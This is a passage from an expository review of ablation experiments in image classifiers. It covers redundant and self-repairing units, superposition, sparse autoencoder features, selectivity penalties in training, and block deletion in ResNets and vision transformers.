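ResNet50 trained on ImageNet had no clones, even in a version with 8,192 units in the last hidden layer. That version still misclassified about 8 percent of its training pictures, and the researchers conclude that the layer was too narrow to hold several copies of every feature it needed. So when removing one unit from an ImageNet network barely changes overall accuracy, the reason may be that accuracy is averaged over 1,000 classes, rather than that the unit is redundant.

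### Why group removal cannot show self-repair

A positive interaction is evidence that one unit can make up for the loss of another. It doesn't reveal whether the second unit was already doing the same job or took it over after the removal. Suppose the duplicate-unit classifier is rebuilt with B in a later layer, where it receives the original cat signal *x* minus A's activation:

$$B = \text{ReLU}(x - A)$$

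For a cat, *x* and A are both 1, so B is 0. Zeroing A raises B to 1, so their sum stays at 1. Zeroing B alone changes nothing, because B is already 0. Zeroing both makes the classifier label every picture a dog.

The accuracy drops are 0, 0 and 50 points and the interaction is +50, the same as for the duplicates. But the original classifier shows redundancy, because B outputs 1 for cats whether or not A is present, while the rebuilt one shows self-repair, because B becomes active only when A is missing. Recording B's activation before and after removing A would distinguish the two cases.

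Most of the experiments above could not have detected self-repair. Units within a layer of these networks do not feed into one another, so B could not respond to the loss of A if both were in the same layer. Any response would have to come from a later layer, and the studies measured only the network's final answers. Hayne and colleagues list among their limitations that they recorded how performance changed at the output but not what else changed inside the network.

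## Directions that do not line up with single units

Removing whole units, one at a time or in groups, assumes that units are the right parts to remove. But the next layer can use a weighted combination of units as easily as a single unit. A unit could be a special direction that training has aligned with something in the images, or it could be no more special than any other direction.

### Information along a diagonal

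In a simple example, a layer has two units, A and B, whose activations both rise with the picture's brightness, *b*, a whole number from 1 to 9. A cat adds 1 to A and a dog adds 1 to B, so a cat produces (*b* + 1, *b*) and a dog produces (*b*, *b* + 1). The next layer classifies the picture as a cat when A − B is above 0, and it is always right. But if every brightness is equally common for both cats and dogs, unit A has a mean of 6 for cats and 5 for dogs, so its class selectivity index is only 0.09.

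The class lies along the diagonal on which A rises as B falls. As a vector of length 1, this direction is *v* = (1/√2, −1/√2). Removing it turns the activations *x* into *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*, as before, so a cat at (7, 6) and a dog at (6, 7) both end up at (6.5, 6.5), and the next layer can't tell them apart. Removing the other diagonal, the sum of A and B, deletes the brightness and does no harm:

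| Removed | Cat at (7, 6) becomes | Accuracy over all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | (0, 6) | 50% |
| Unit B | (7, 0) | 50% |
| Difference between A and B | (6.5, 6.5) | 50% |
| Sum of A and B | (0.5, −0.5) | 100% |

Zeroing the units shows that both matter, but not that the network uses only the difference between them.

### Noise in every direction

Morcos and colleagues recognized that removing units tests only the directions that line up with units. To test others, they added random noise to every unit of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If σᵢ² is the variance of unit *i* over the training pictures, the disturbed activation is

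$$x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; s\,\sigma_i^2)$$

where ε is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, and *s* sets its strength. Scaling the noise to each unit's variance keeps it from swamping units that vary little while barely touching those that vary a lot. As the researchers increased *s*, networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, as they also did under cumulative unit removal.

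Removing a chosen direction *v* deletes all activity along *v* and leaves the activity at right angles to it unchanged, whereas adding noise disturbs every direction at once. In a layer of 512 units, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each unit also has a standard deviation of 1 along any other direction, and the whole disturbance has a length of about √512, or 23. A network could therefore fail because one crucial direction became noisier or because hundreds of small errors added up. The experiment shows that memorizing networks tolerate general disturbance less well, but it doesn't show that they rely on particular directions.

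Noise scaled to each unit's variance can also be large relative to the variance along some directions. In the cat-and-dog layer, noise with a tenth of each unit's variance hardly obscures the brightness but lowers accuracy to about 80 percent, because A − B varies much less than A or B does. A memorizing network might be fragile for the same reason, if it encodes its labels in directions where activity normally varies little.

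### Rotating a layer

Well before 2018, researchers disagreed about whether single units are special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit with those that had the highest activity along a random direction. In both an MNIST network and AlexNet, the pictures in each set seemed to share a theme, such as a rounded upper stroke in the MNIST digits. They concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

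They judged the themes by eye, and people can find something in common among almost any ten pictures. *Network Dissection* used a stricter test, a comparison with human outlines of visual concepts, and a random rotation of the layer removed most of the matches. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of matching concepts fell as the rotation increased. Both studies examined what a direction responds to, but neither tested whether the network needs it.

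Zhou and colleagues tested that with an ablation in three steps:

1. Multiply the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix *Q*, which gives new coordinates *r* = *Qx*.
2. Set one of the new coordinates to zero.
3. Multiply by the inverse of *Q* to return to the original units, and let the later layers run.

This is the same operation as the formula above, with one row of *Q* as *v*. For the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the rows of *Q* are 256 random directions to compare with the 256 units. Zhou and colleagues made the same comparison for the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet18. In both networks, removing single units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did. Removing units also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers magnified the scale of their plots a thousand times to show it.

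Some geometry helps to explain the result. For any picture, the squared amounts that the 256 separate removals take away add up to the same total for units as for rotated directions:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{256} (q_k \cdot x)^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2$$

Here *q*ₖ is the *k*th row of *Q*. Suppose only the bed unit is active on a picture, with an activation of 10. Zeroing the bed unit removes all of this activation, and zeroing any other unit removes none. Removing a random direction typically changes the activation vector by a length of about 0.6 and lowers the bed unit's activation by only 0.04. Zeroing a single unit can do concentrated damage because the activity on a given picture is concentrated in a few units. This concentration is a real property of the trained network, since a layer with activity spread evenly in all directions would give the same result before and after rotation.

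Removing a random direction can also make activations negative, which a ReLU never does. This should make random directions look more important, so it can't explain why they mattered less.

Comparing a unit with random directions is a weak test, however, because a well-chosen combination of units may matter more than any single unit, even when one unit matters more than every random direction. The difference between A and B shows this. For the same reason, Leavitt and Morcos had to check whether training networks to have less selective units had just moved the selectivity to combinations of units.

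### More features than units

In this literature, *features* are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) takes this view partly because many units respond to mixtures of unrelated things. *Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer of *n* units can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must overlap. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) applies this idea to convolutional networks.

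Two units can represent three features if the features appear one at a time. Suppose a dog produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a tower (0.6, 0.8). To detect dogs, the next layer can take the dot product of the activations with the dog's direction, which gives 1 for a dog but also 0.6 for a tower. This unwanted 0.6 is called *interference*. Subtracting 0.9 and applying a ReLU removes it, leaving 0.1 for the dog and 0 for the tower. The same method detects cars and towers. But if a dog and a car appear together, the activations are (1, 1), and the tower detector receives 1.4 and fires even though no tower is present.

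Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most pictures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. A nonlinear step can suppress rare, small interference, but it also shrinks the signal, as it shrank the dog's from 1 to 0.1.

This changes how to read a unit ablation that does no damage. If a feature has direction *w* and is the only one present, zeroing unit *i* lowers its signal from 1 to

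$$1 - w_i^2$$

A tower feature distributed evenly over 100 units has a weight of 0.1 on each, so zeroing one of them leaves 99 percent of the signal. This may have almost no effect on the network's output, even if the network depends completely on the feature. The feature is spread out rather than redundant, since none of the 100 units holds a copy of the whole feature and removing 20 of them would remove 20 percent of the signal. A null result shows at most that the unit doesn't hold most of an important feature by itself, and it doesn't show even that if another unit duplicates it.

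Removing the tower's whole direction weakens the dog's signal. It changes the dog's activations from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), so the dog's signal falls to 0.64, below the threshold of 0.9, and the network also misses the dog. When directions overlap, a large loss after removing one of them doesn't show that its own feature was responsible.

Units can respond to mixtures of features without superposition. Both units in the cat-and-dog layer mix class with brightness, although the layer has only two features and enough dimensions to represent them at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions rather than by how units respond. Not every important feature can be spread thinly across many units, since removing one AlexNet unit lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

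### Selectivity in larger vision models

AlexNet is small by current standards, and the balance between selective and mixed units may change with size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared vision models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion weights. They looked for *Rosetta Neurons*, units that respond similarly in separately trained models. They ran two models on the same 50,000 images and kept pairs of units that were each other's closest match by correlation.

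Larger models had more of these shared units, but their number grew more slowly than the total number of units, as that total raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the total therefore multiplies the number of shared units by 1.4 to 1.6 and reduces the fraction of units that are shared by about 19 to 29 percent.

To test whether a unit was selective, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, the 20 images that activated the unit most, with maps of where it was active. They asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. In larger models, a higher proportion of Rosetta Neurons passed this test, while a lower proportion of the other units did. The researchers found this pattern in OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with text, in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and in image generators.

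Dravid and colleagues explain both trends as competition between features for limited capacity. In their model, the importance of the *r*th most important feature is proportional to *r*^(−β), with β above 1, and the most important features get the units most nearly dedicated to a single feature. The number of features with a nearly dedicated unit then grows as *N*^(1/β), where *N* is the number of units. The measured powers correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. DINOv3, a later model, did not show the steady growth in shared units. Dravid and colleagues tentatively attribute this to extra constraints in its training.

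Selectivity here means responding to one coherent visual feature, such as stripes or curved edges, so it isn't the class selectivity index. It depends on the 20 images that activate each unit most strongly and on GPT-5.4's judgment. In a check on 100 units at a time, GPT-5.4 saw ten new images per unit, half of which strongly activated the unit, and sorted 79 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Dravid and colleagues removed no units from the vision models, so it is still unknown whether the increasingly selective units are also increasingly important. But if most units in a large model are becoming more mixed, removing one at random will reveal less about any particular feature than it did in AlexNet.

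### Removing learned features

Researchers now often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few learned directions at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each *d*ₖ is a learned direction, and its strength on the current input, *z*ₖ, is usually zero. To remove feature *k*, researchers subtract *z*ₖ*d*ₖ rather than everything along *d*ₖ. On a picture of a dog, an ideal autoencoder would give the tower feature a strength of zero, so removing that feature would not change the activations.

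Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to find directions to ablate in a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy. The autoencoder learned 8,192 features from the 768 feature maps of the network's last stage. Sharma picked eight features with a recognizable theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and zeroed each one on the 50 image patches where it was most active. For comparison, Sharma blurred the part of the photograph around each patch.

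| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Zero a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the area around the patch | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Zeroing the chosen features had more effect than zeroing random ones, but about 2 percent of the effect of blurring. For three of the eight, all 50 top patches came from a single family of aircraft, yet zeroing those features changed no predictions. Self-repair is an unlikely explanation, because only averaging and the classifier come after this layer. Many features probably share the evidence for each aircraft, and Sharma removed only one at a time. The pictures were also easy. The probability of the correct class fell by less than 0.001 on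 average, which implies that the network was nearly certain to begin with. Blurring an area removes everything in it, including what other features respond to.

A much larger effect appears in Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, which used ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Suppressing the main "church" feature lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. However, Flovik did not subtract the feature. The method shrinks the final layer's weights according to how much the feature contributes to each unit:

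$$w_{ij}' = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *j* to class *i*, *c*ⱼ is the feature's weight on unit *j*, and α is a strength the researcher chooses. If *c*ⱼ is 0.2, an α of 5 cuts unit *j* off from every class. At high strength, this in effect removes a group of units selected partly by the feature's weights, along with anything else those units represent. As α rose, church accuracy stayed stable and then dropped sharply, so the size of the effect depends on α as well as on the feature.

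Flovik also suppressed a feature that responded to tower-like shapes in both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps but hardly changed on churches. Flovik suggests that the network can recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass and steeples. If so, the same feature can look essential for one class and unnecessary for another that also activates it.

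A learned feature also depends on the autoencoder that found it. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random seeds and paired the features whose directions agreed most closely. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors without naming a class. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

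Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners. Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, so their effects may differ. The measured importance of a learned feature can therefore change with the autoencoder's random seed, even when the network under study stays the same.

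## Changing selectivity during training

Nearly all the removals so far took place in networks that had finished training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos object that such experiments can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units. During training, the weights in later layers adapt to the units that feed them, so the damage from removing a selective unit comes partly from this adaptation. A network that never learned any selective units might have done just as well. To find out, researchers have to change selectivity during training and compare the finished networks. Two common training methods, dropout and batch normalization, already change selectivity indirectly.

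### Dropout and spare copies

Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout reduces a network's reliance on single directions only up to a point. Dropout switches off random units at every training step, and a memorizing network can withstand this by storing the same information in several units. But training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires, so the network should become fragile once the fraction of units removed exceeds that rate.

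Suppose a network stores each memorized label in five units, any one of which is enough. If a random 30 percent of units are missing, the chance that all five are missing is about 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent. At 60 percent missing it is 8 percent, and at 80 percent it is 33 percent. Storing the label in more units would help when more of the network is missing, but a network that trains with 30 percent dropout gains almost nothing from the extra copies.

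To test the argument, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some on true labels and some on random ones. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate. When more units were removed, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster, while those trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. Higher dropout rates also made random labels harder to fit, so dropout does discourage memorization.

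Copying would produce these curves, but the researchers didn't look for the copies themselves. Once the fraction of units removed exceeds the dropout rate, later layers also receive less input than they did in training, which could cause a decline by itself. That can't explain why the two kinds of network differ, since both were trained at the same dropout rates. Researchers have also proposed that dropout causes backup heads in transformers by training the network to keep spares. These heads take over after another component is lost.

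Zhou and colleagues examined how dropout affects the damage that removing one unit does to a single class. Their standard AlexNet for Places used dropout only in its fully connected layers. They trained another version that also dropped a random half of the conv5 feature maps at each step. After training, removing any one conv5 unit from this version did much less damage to the class it hurt most, and fewer conv5 units matched human concepts. Dropout had spread the class information across the layer, and accuracy was 2 percent lower.

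In conv4, the layer before, removing a single unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than in the standard network. Zhou and colleagues call this compensation. It developed during training and not in response to an ablation, so it isn't self-repair. It means that specialization suppressed in one layer can appear in another.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization seems to reduce reliance on single directions. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then removed feature maps in random order. The networks with batch normalization kept substantially more of their accuracy. Their feature maps had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class.

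That combination is possible because a unit active for half the classes has a lower index than the dog unit from earlier but supplies more information. Batch normalization appears to favor such units. Part of the rise in mutual information may instead occur because the networks without batch normalization had many dead feature maps, which are never active and so carry no information. Dead maps can't explain why those networks were more fragile, because removing them changes nothing.

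Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Accuracy stayed about the same, and removing single units did less damage to the worst-hit class in every layer they tested. So selectivity can fall without a loss of accuracy. But batch normalization also speeds up training and rescales every activation, and either effect could have offset a loss of accuracy caused by lower selectivity.

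### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos wanted to change selectivity more directly, so they added it to the loss that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, where *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class *c*. The second term contains the mean class selectivity index, μ_SI, averaged first within each layer and then across layers so that wide layers do not dominate. The mean excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes.

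A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α at −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the selectivity to 0.22 therefore reduces the total loss as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

They trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each setting. ResNet18 learned Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, while a 20-layer ResNet and a network similar to VGG16 learned CIFAR-10:

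| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About 2% lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About 1% lower |

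The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it was applied to. Applying it only to the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Applying it only to the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Selective units in early layers were therefore the easiest for the networks to do without.

Encouraging selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, even at the weakest setting. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent at α = 5, and at α = 2 it was about 6 points lower than at α = −2, which discourages selectivity. Positive α also produced many dead units in ResNet20, which might have explained the loss, but accuracy still fell sharply after the researchers replaced the ReLU with a version that leaves no units dead.

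The experiment shows that networks do worse with more selectivity than they would ordinarily learn. An early edge detector, for example, serves many classes, so forcing it to prefer one would ruin it. The ordinary amount of selectivity could still be useful, so the result doesn't show that selectivity is harmful in itself.

This kind of intervention doesn't require class labels. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes a way to suppress "monosemantic" neurons, which respond to a single kind of input. The method detects units that are rarely active but deviate strongly from their usual value when they are.

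### Whether the selectivity went elsewhere

A network might keep the penalty low without losing any selectivity. In the two-unit layer where both activations rise with brightness, each unit has an index of only 0.09, so the penalty would be small, but the difference between the two activations separates cats from dogs perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos therefore checked whether their networks had just moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

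One check tested whether the penalty had only rotated the layers. It used the method that Morcos had earlier applied to the 200 CIFAR-10 networks, which finds matching combinations of units in two networks and gives a distance of zero if one layer is a rotated copy of the other. Separately trained networks always differ somewhat, so the researchers first measured the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 low-selectivity networks trained at each setting. They then compared each of these networks with each of 20 ordinary ones. The two sets of distances should have been similar if rotation were the only change, but the distances to ordinary networks were larger at every setting except the weakest one in ResNet18.

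That shows a difference beyond rotation, but not that the difference is in selectivity. For the other check, they searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest mean selectivity. Rotated activations can be negative and the index requires nonnegative values, so they subtracted each direction's lowest value before scoring it. In the brightness layer, this procedure would give the difference between the units a score of 1 and their sum a score of 0, for a mean of 0.5 instead of 0.09. In the real networks, the highest mean they found fell as the penalty grew stronger. They call this mean an upper bound, but the true maximum may be higher because a search can miss the best rotation.

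These checks also help with another loophole, adding a constant to a unit's activations to lower its index. Adding 90 to every activation of the dog unit changes its means from 9 and 1 to 99 and 91, and its index from 0.8 to 0.04. No information is lost, because the next layer can subtract the constant. Subtracting the lowest value removes any such constant, and the best selectivity still fell after that subtraction. Adding a constant also doesn't change *precision*, the share of a unit's most activating pictures that belong to their most common class, and the penalty lowered that too.

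In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best selectivity hardly changed with the strength of the penalty, so the check can't rule out that selectivity had moved to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output layer limits the effect. This makes sense because the output layer has to compute each class score from a weighted combination of its inputs. For late layers, the safer conclusion is that a network can do without selectivity in single units, though it may still need selective directions.

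### When the penalty starts

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selectivity if they need so little of it. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 over 90 passes through ImageNet. It rose sharply during the first pass in all four of the network's groups of layers, then fell back over the next few passes in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

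They also removed feature maps at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more damage early in training than later, though the trend was less clear in the second. Even early on, removing random maps did more damage in these groups than removing selective ones. In the last group, removing the most selective maps did more damage throughout training than removing random ones.

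Ranadive and colleagues then applied the penalty to the first three groups with α at −20, much stronger than the setting that had ruined accuracy in the 2020 experiments. Applying it from the start of training clearly lowered final accuracy. When they waited one to five passes before applying it, the network was almost as accurate as without a penalty. They conclude that selective units in early and intermediate layers remain from a brief period when the network needed them.

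The harm from the early penalty seems to depend on its timing, not just on its size relative to the classification loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9, and at this strength a mean selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss. But the cross-entropy is much lower later in training, so the same penalty should weigh more heavily then, and it did hardly any harm.

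The network probably does not strictly need early selectivity. When the researchers switched the penalty off after the first few passes, the network recovered, but this took more than 20 further passes. Pushing selectivity up or down also made the network predict some classes too often at first, so the penalty may have disrupted early learning in a way that has little to do with selective units. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective early units provide a crude shortcut, because early and late layers carry unusually similar information at that stage, but they do not establish the mechanism.

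Morcos and Leavitt worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. It agrees with their earlier result that mild penalties are harmless, since applying the penalty from the start of training made little difference at α = −1. But the 2-point gain that ResNet18 had shown at the same setting did not appear. That gain may depend on the network, the dataset, or penalizing all the layers.

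### Corrupted and adversarial pictures

Those accuracy figures all come from clean pictures, and the results differ on distorted ones. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested their networks on pictures with blur, noise and other common distortions. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on distorted Tiny ImageNet pictures from 13.5 to 17 percent, with gains on all 15 kinds of distortion. The results were similar after they controlled for the difference in accuracy on clean pictures.

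Adversarial pictures, which an attacker makes by using the network's own gradients to find tiny pixel changes that will cause a mistake, gave the opposite result. The less selective a network was, the easier it was to fool. In low-selectivity networks, a small change to the input tended to change the output more, and units were sensitive to small changes more consistently across pictures. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this makes them easier to attack.

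The choice of training pictures also affected selectivity. Training on adversarial pictures raised it, while training with a method that mixes distorted versions of each picture lowered it. Whether a network needs selectivity therefore depends on the kinds of pictures it has to classify. Reducing selectivity can make a network easier to attack even when accuracy on clean test pictures doesn't fall.

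### What an ordinary network uses

In a summary for general readers, Meta AI (2020) asked whether selectivity helps networks work or is only a by-product. It concluded that if researchers can train networks to recognize cats equally well without cat neurons, they should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

This doesn't follow, as the two tiny cat-and-dog classifiers show. The one with joint units is always right although neither unit is selective, so the task doesn't require selective units. But the one with duplicate units relies on two selective units, and its accuracy falls to chance without them. Understanding how that classifier works therefore requires looking at its selective units.

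Penalized training shows what a network could have learned, while ablation tests what a particular network uses. The ablation evidence supports the view that cat neurons matter, since an ordinary AlexNet needs its bed unit to recognize many bedrooms. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) draws the more modest conclusion that selectivity is not necessary for better performance, which fits the penalty experiments.

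With a mean selectivity of 0.22, up to 44 percent of units could score above 0.5, so the ResNet18 that gained 2 points could still have had many selective units. The 20-fold reduction in ResNet20 is much stronger evidence that few units were selective, because a mean of about 0.011 allows at most about 2 percent of units above 0.5, counting every layer equally. But that network lost about 2 percent in accuracy, which could be a small loss on each of the ten classes or a loss of 20 points on cats alone. The reported figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether recognition of cats suffered.

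In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers trust appealing pictures and intuitions about single units too readily, and should state predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. They think finding a selective unit proves little, because the unit might not matter to the network. They suggest a stronger prediction: if single selective units matter, removing units that respond to curves should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, with larger drops for more selective units. If combinations of units matter more, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single unit.

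Zhou and colleagues had already tested something close to the first prediction, using classes instead of curves. They found that ablating a more selective unit does more damage to the class it affects most. They compared single units only with random directions, so they didn't test the rival prediction about combinations chosen to represent a feature. Leavitt and Morcos also phrase the stronger prediction as a test of whether selectivity is *necessary* for the best accuracy. But by their own objection to ablation, a positive result would show that the trained network uses those units, not that it had to learn them.

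## Removing layers and blocks from image networks

Researchers have also removed whole layers from trained networks. Later layers can change their outputs when an earlier layer is removed, whereas removing a unit doesn't affect the other units in its layer. The damage depends heavily on whether the network has residual connections.

### Eight paths through three blocks

In a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input. If *y*ᵢ₋₁ is the input to block *i* and *f*ᵢ is what the block's layers compute, then

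$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

The network therefore carries a running sum from block to block, and the route around *f*ᵢ is the residual connection. Deleting block *i* sets *f*ᵢ to zero, so *y*ᵢ equals *y*ᵢ₋₁, and everything that earlier blocks added still reaches the later ones. Written out for three blocks, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

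Information can pass through or around each of the three blocks, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path passes through no blocks, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Deleting block 2 removes the four paths that use it. The remaining four use no blocks, only block 1, only block 3, or both blocks 1 and 3.

These eight routes are not eight separate terms in the output, because the blocks contain ReLUs. Block 3's output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for the parts, so deleting block 2 can change what block 3 adds in ways that counting paths doesn't capture. If each block just multiplied its input by a constant (*a*, *b* or *c*), the output would be *y*₀(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)(1 + *c*), which expands into eight terms, and deleting block 2 by setting *b* to zero would leave four.

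### Deleting layers from ResNet and VGG

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks and a 15-layer VGG network without residual connections, both trained on CIFAR-10. They gave every VGG layer 128 feature maps so that the remaining layers would still fit together if any one were removed.

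Deleting any single layer from VGG raised its error to about 90 percent, which is chance level. Deleting most single blocks from the ResNet had no noticeable effect, but deleting a block that also shrinks the feature maps modestly reduced accuracy. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

Deleting a VGG layer can make the network fail even if the layer does nothing vital. Suppose a layer only reordered the previous layer's maps. Deleting it would remove no information about the picture, but the next layer would apply its weights to the wrong maps and the network would fail. In Li and Janson's terms, this damage is spoofing rather than deletion. The blocks of a ResNet all add to the same running sum, so deleting one disturbs the next block's input much less.

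When Veit and colleagues deleted several random blocks at once, the ResNet's error rose smoothly. It was about 6 percent with all 54 blocks, about 20 percent with 10 missing, and much worse with 20 missing. They call the drop in performance up to 10 deletions slight, although the network was making more than three times as many mistakes. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or one in 1,024. (The paper gives roughly one in a million, which looks like a slip.)

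Smooth decline is typical of an *ensemble*, a set of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. Veit and colleagues conclude that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks, though they note that it is not strictly one. To find out which paths matter, they measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, along individual paths. Almost all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 percent of the total. When *d* of *n* blocks are missing, the share of paths through *x* blocks that survives is

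$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

When 10 of the network's 54 blocks are deleted, 34 percent of the paths through 5 blocks stay intact, compared with 1.5 percent of those through 17 and 0.04 percent of those through 27, the most common length. A larger share of short paths stays intact, which fits the network's tolerance of deletions.

The network tolerated missing blocks even though it hadn't been trained with blocks missing. Veit and colleagues also tried stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training, and it made the network only slightly more tolerant. This is relevant to the proposal that dropout causes backup heads in transformers, since it shows that a network can develop this tolerance without having parts removed during training.

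### Blocks that refine an estimate

The ensemble account doesn't explain how a block can still work when its input has changed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that successive blocks refine the same features instead of computing new ones. If so, removing a block leaves a rougher estimate that later blocks can still use. The blocks that shrink the feature maps do change the features, which may be why deleting them did more damage.

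The test used a 50-layer ResNet and 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The network has four stages, and the blocks within each stage produce feature maps of the same size. In the first three stages, the values after each block were on average close to the stage's final values, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. The last stage fit this pattern less well.

If blocks do refine an estimate, self-repair could follow. Suppose the correct value of a feature is 10, and each of three blocks adds half the remaining distance. The estimate goes from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Without block 2, it goes from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5, because block 3 now adds 2.5 instead of 1.25. Deleting block 2 lowers the final estimate by only 1.25, even though block 2 had added 2.5. If block 3 had still added 1.25, the estimate would have ended at 6.25, lower by the full 2.5.

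Both versions have the same eight paths, and deleting block 2 leaves the same four, so we can't distinguish them by counting paths. Greff and colleagues recorded the blocks only in the intact network, so their measurements can't distinguish the versions either.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) also supports the ensemble view. It reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61 and 6.37 percent for two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of weights. This shows that a shallow, wide network can match a deep one, but it is only indirect evidence about what a deep network does when a block is missing.

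### Deleting blocks from vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each as a vector. Its attention layers move information between patches, and its fully connected layers, known as MLPs, process each patch separately. Both kinds of layer have residual connections.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, deleted attention layers, MLPs and whole blocks from trained vision transformers. Deleting any one of these caused no substantial loss of accuracy, except in the first block. When they deleted several at random but always kept the first block, accuracy declined gradually. Larger models tolerated more deletions, and deleting attention layers reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number of MLPs.

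Models trained on more pictures tolerated deletions less well. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that these models may use more of their capacity. This explanation resembles the description-length argument about memorizing networks, but the larger training sets generally made the models more accurate on new pictures, so tolerance of missing layers is not a simple sign of good generalization.

### A control of the same size

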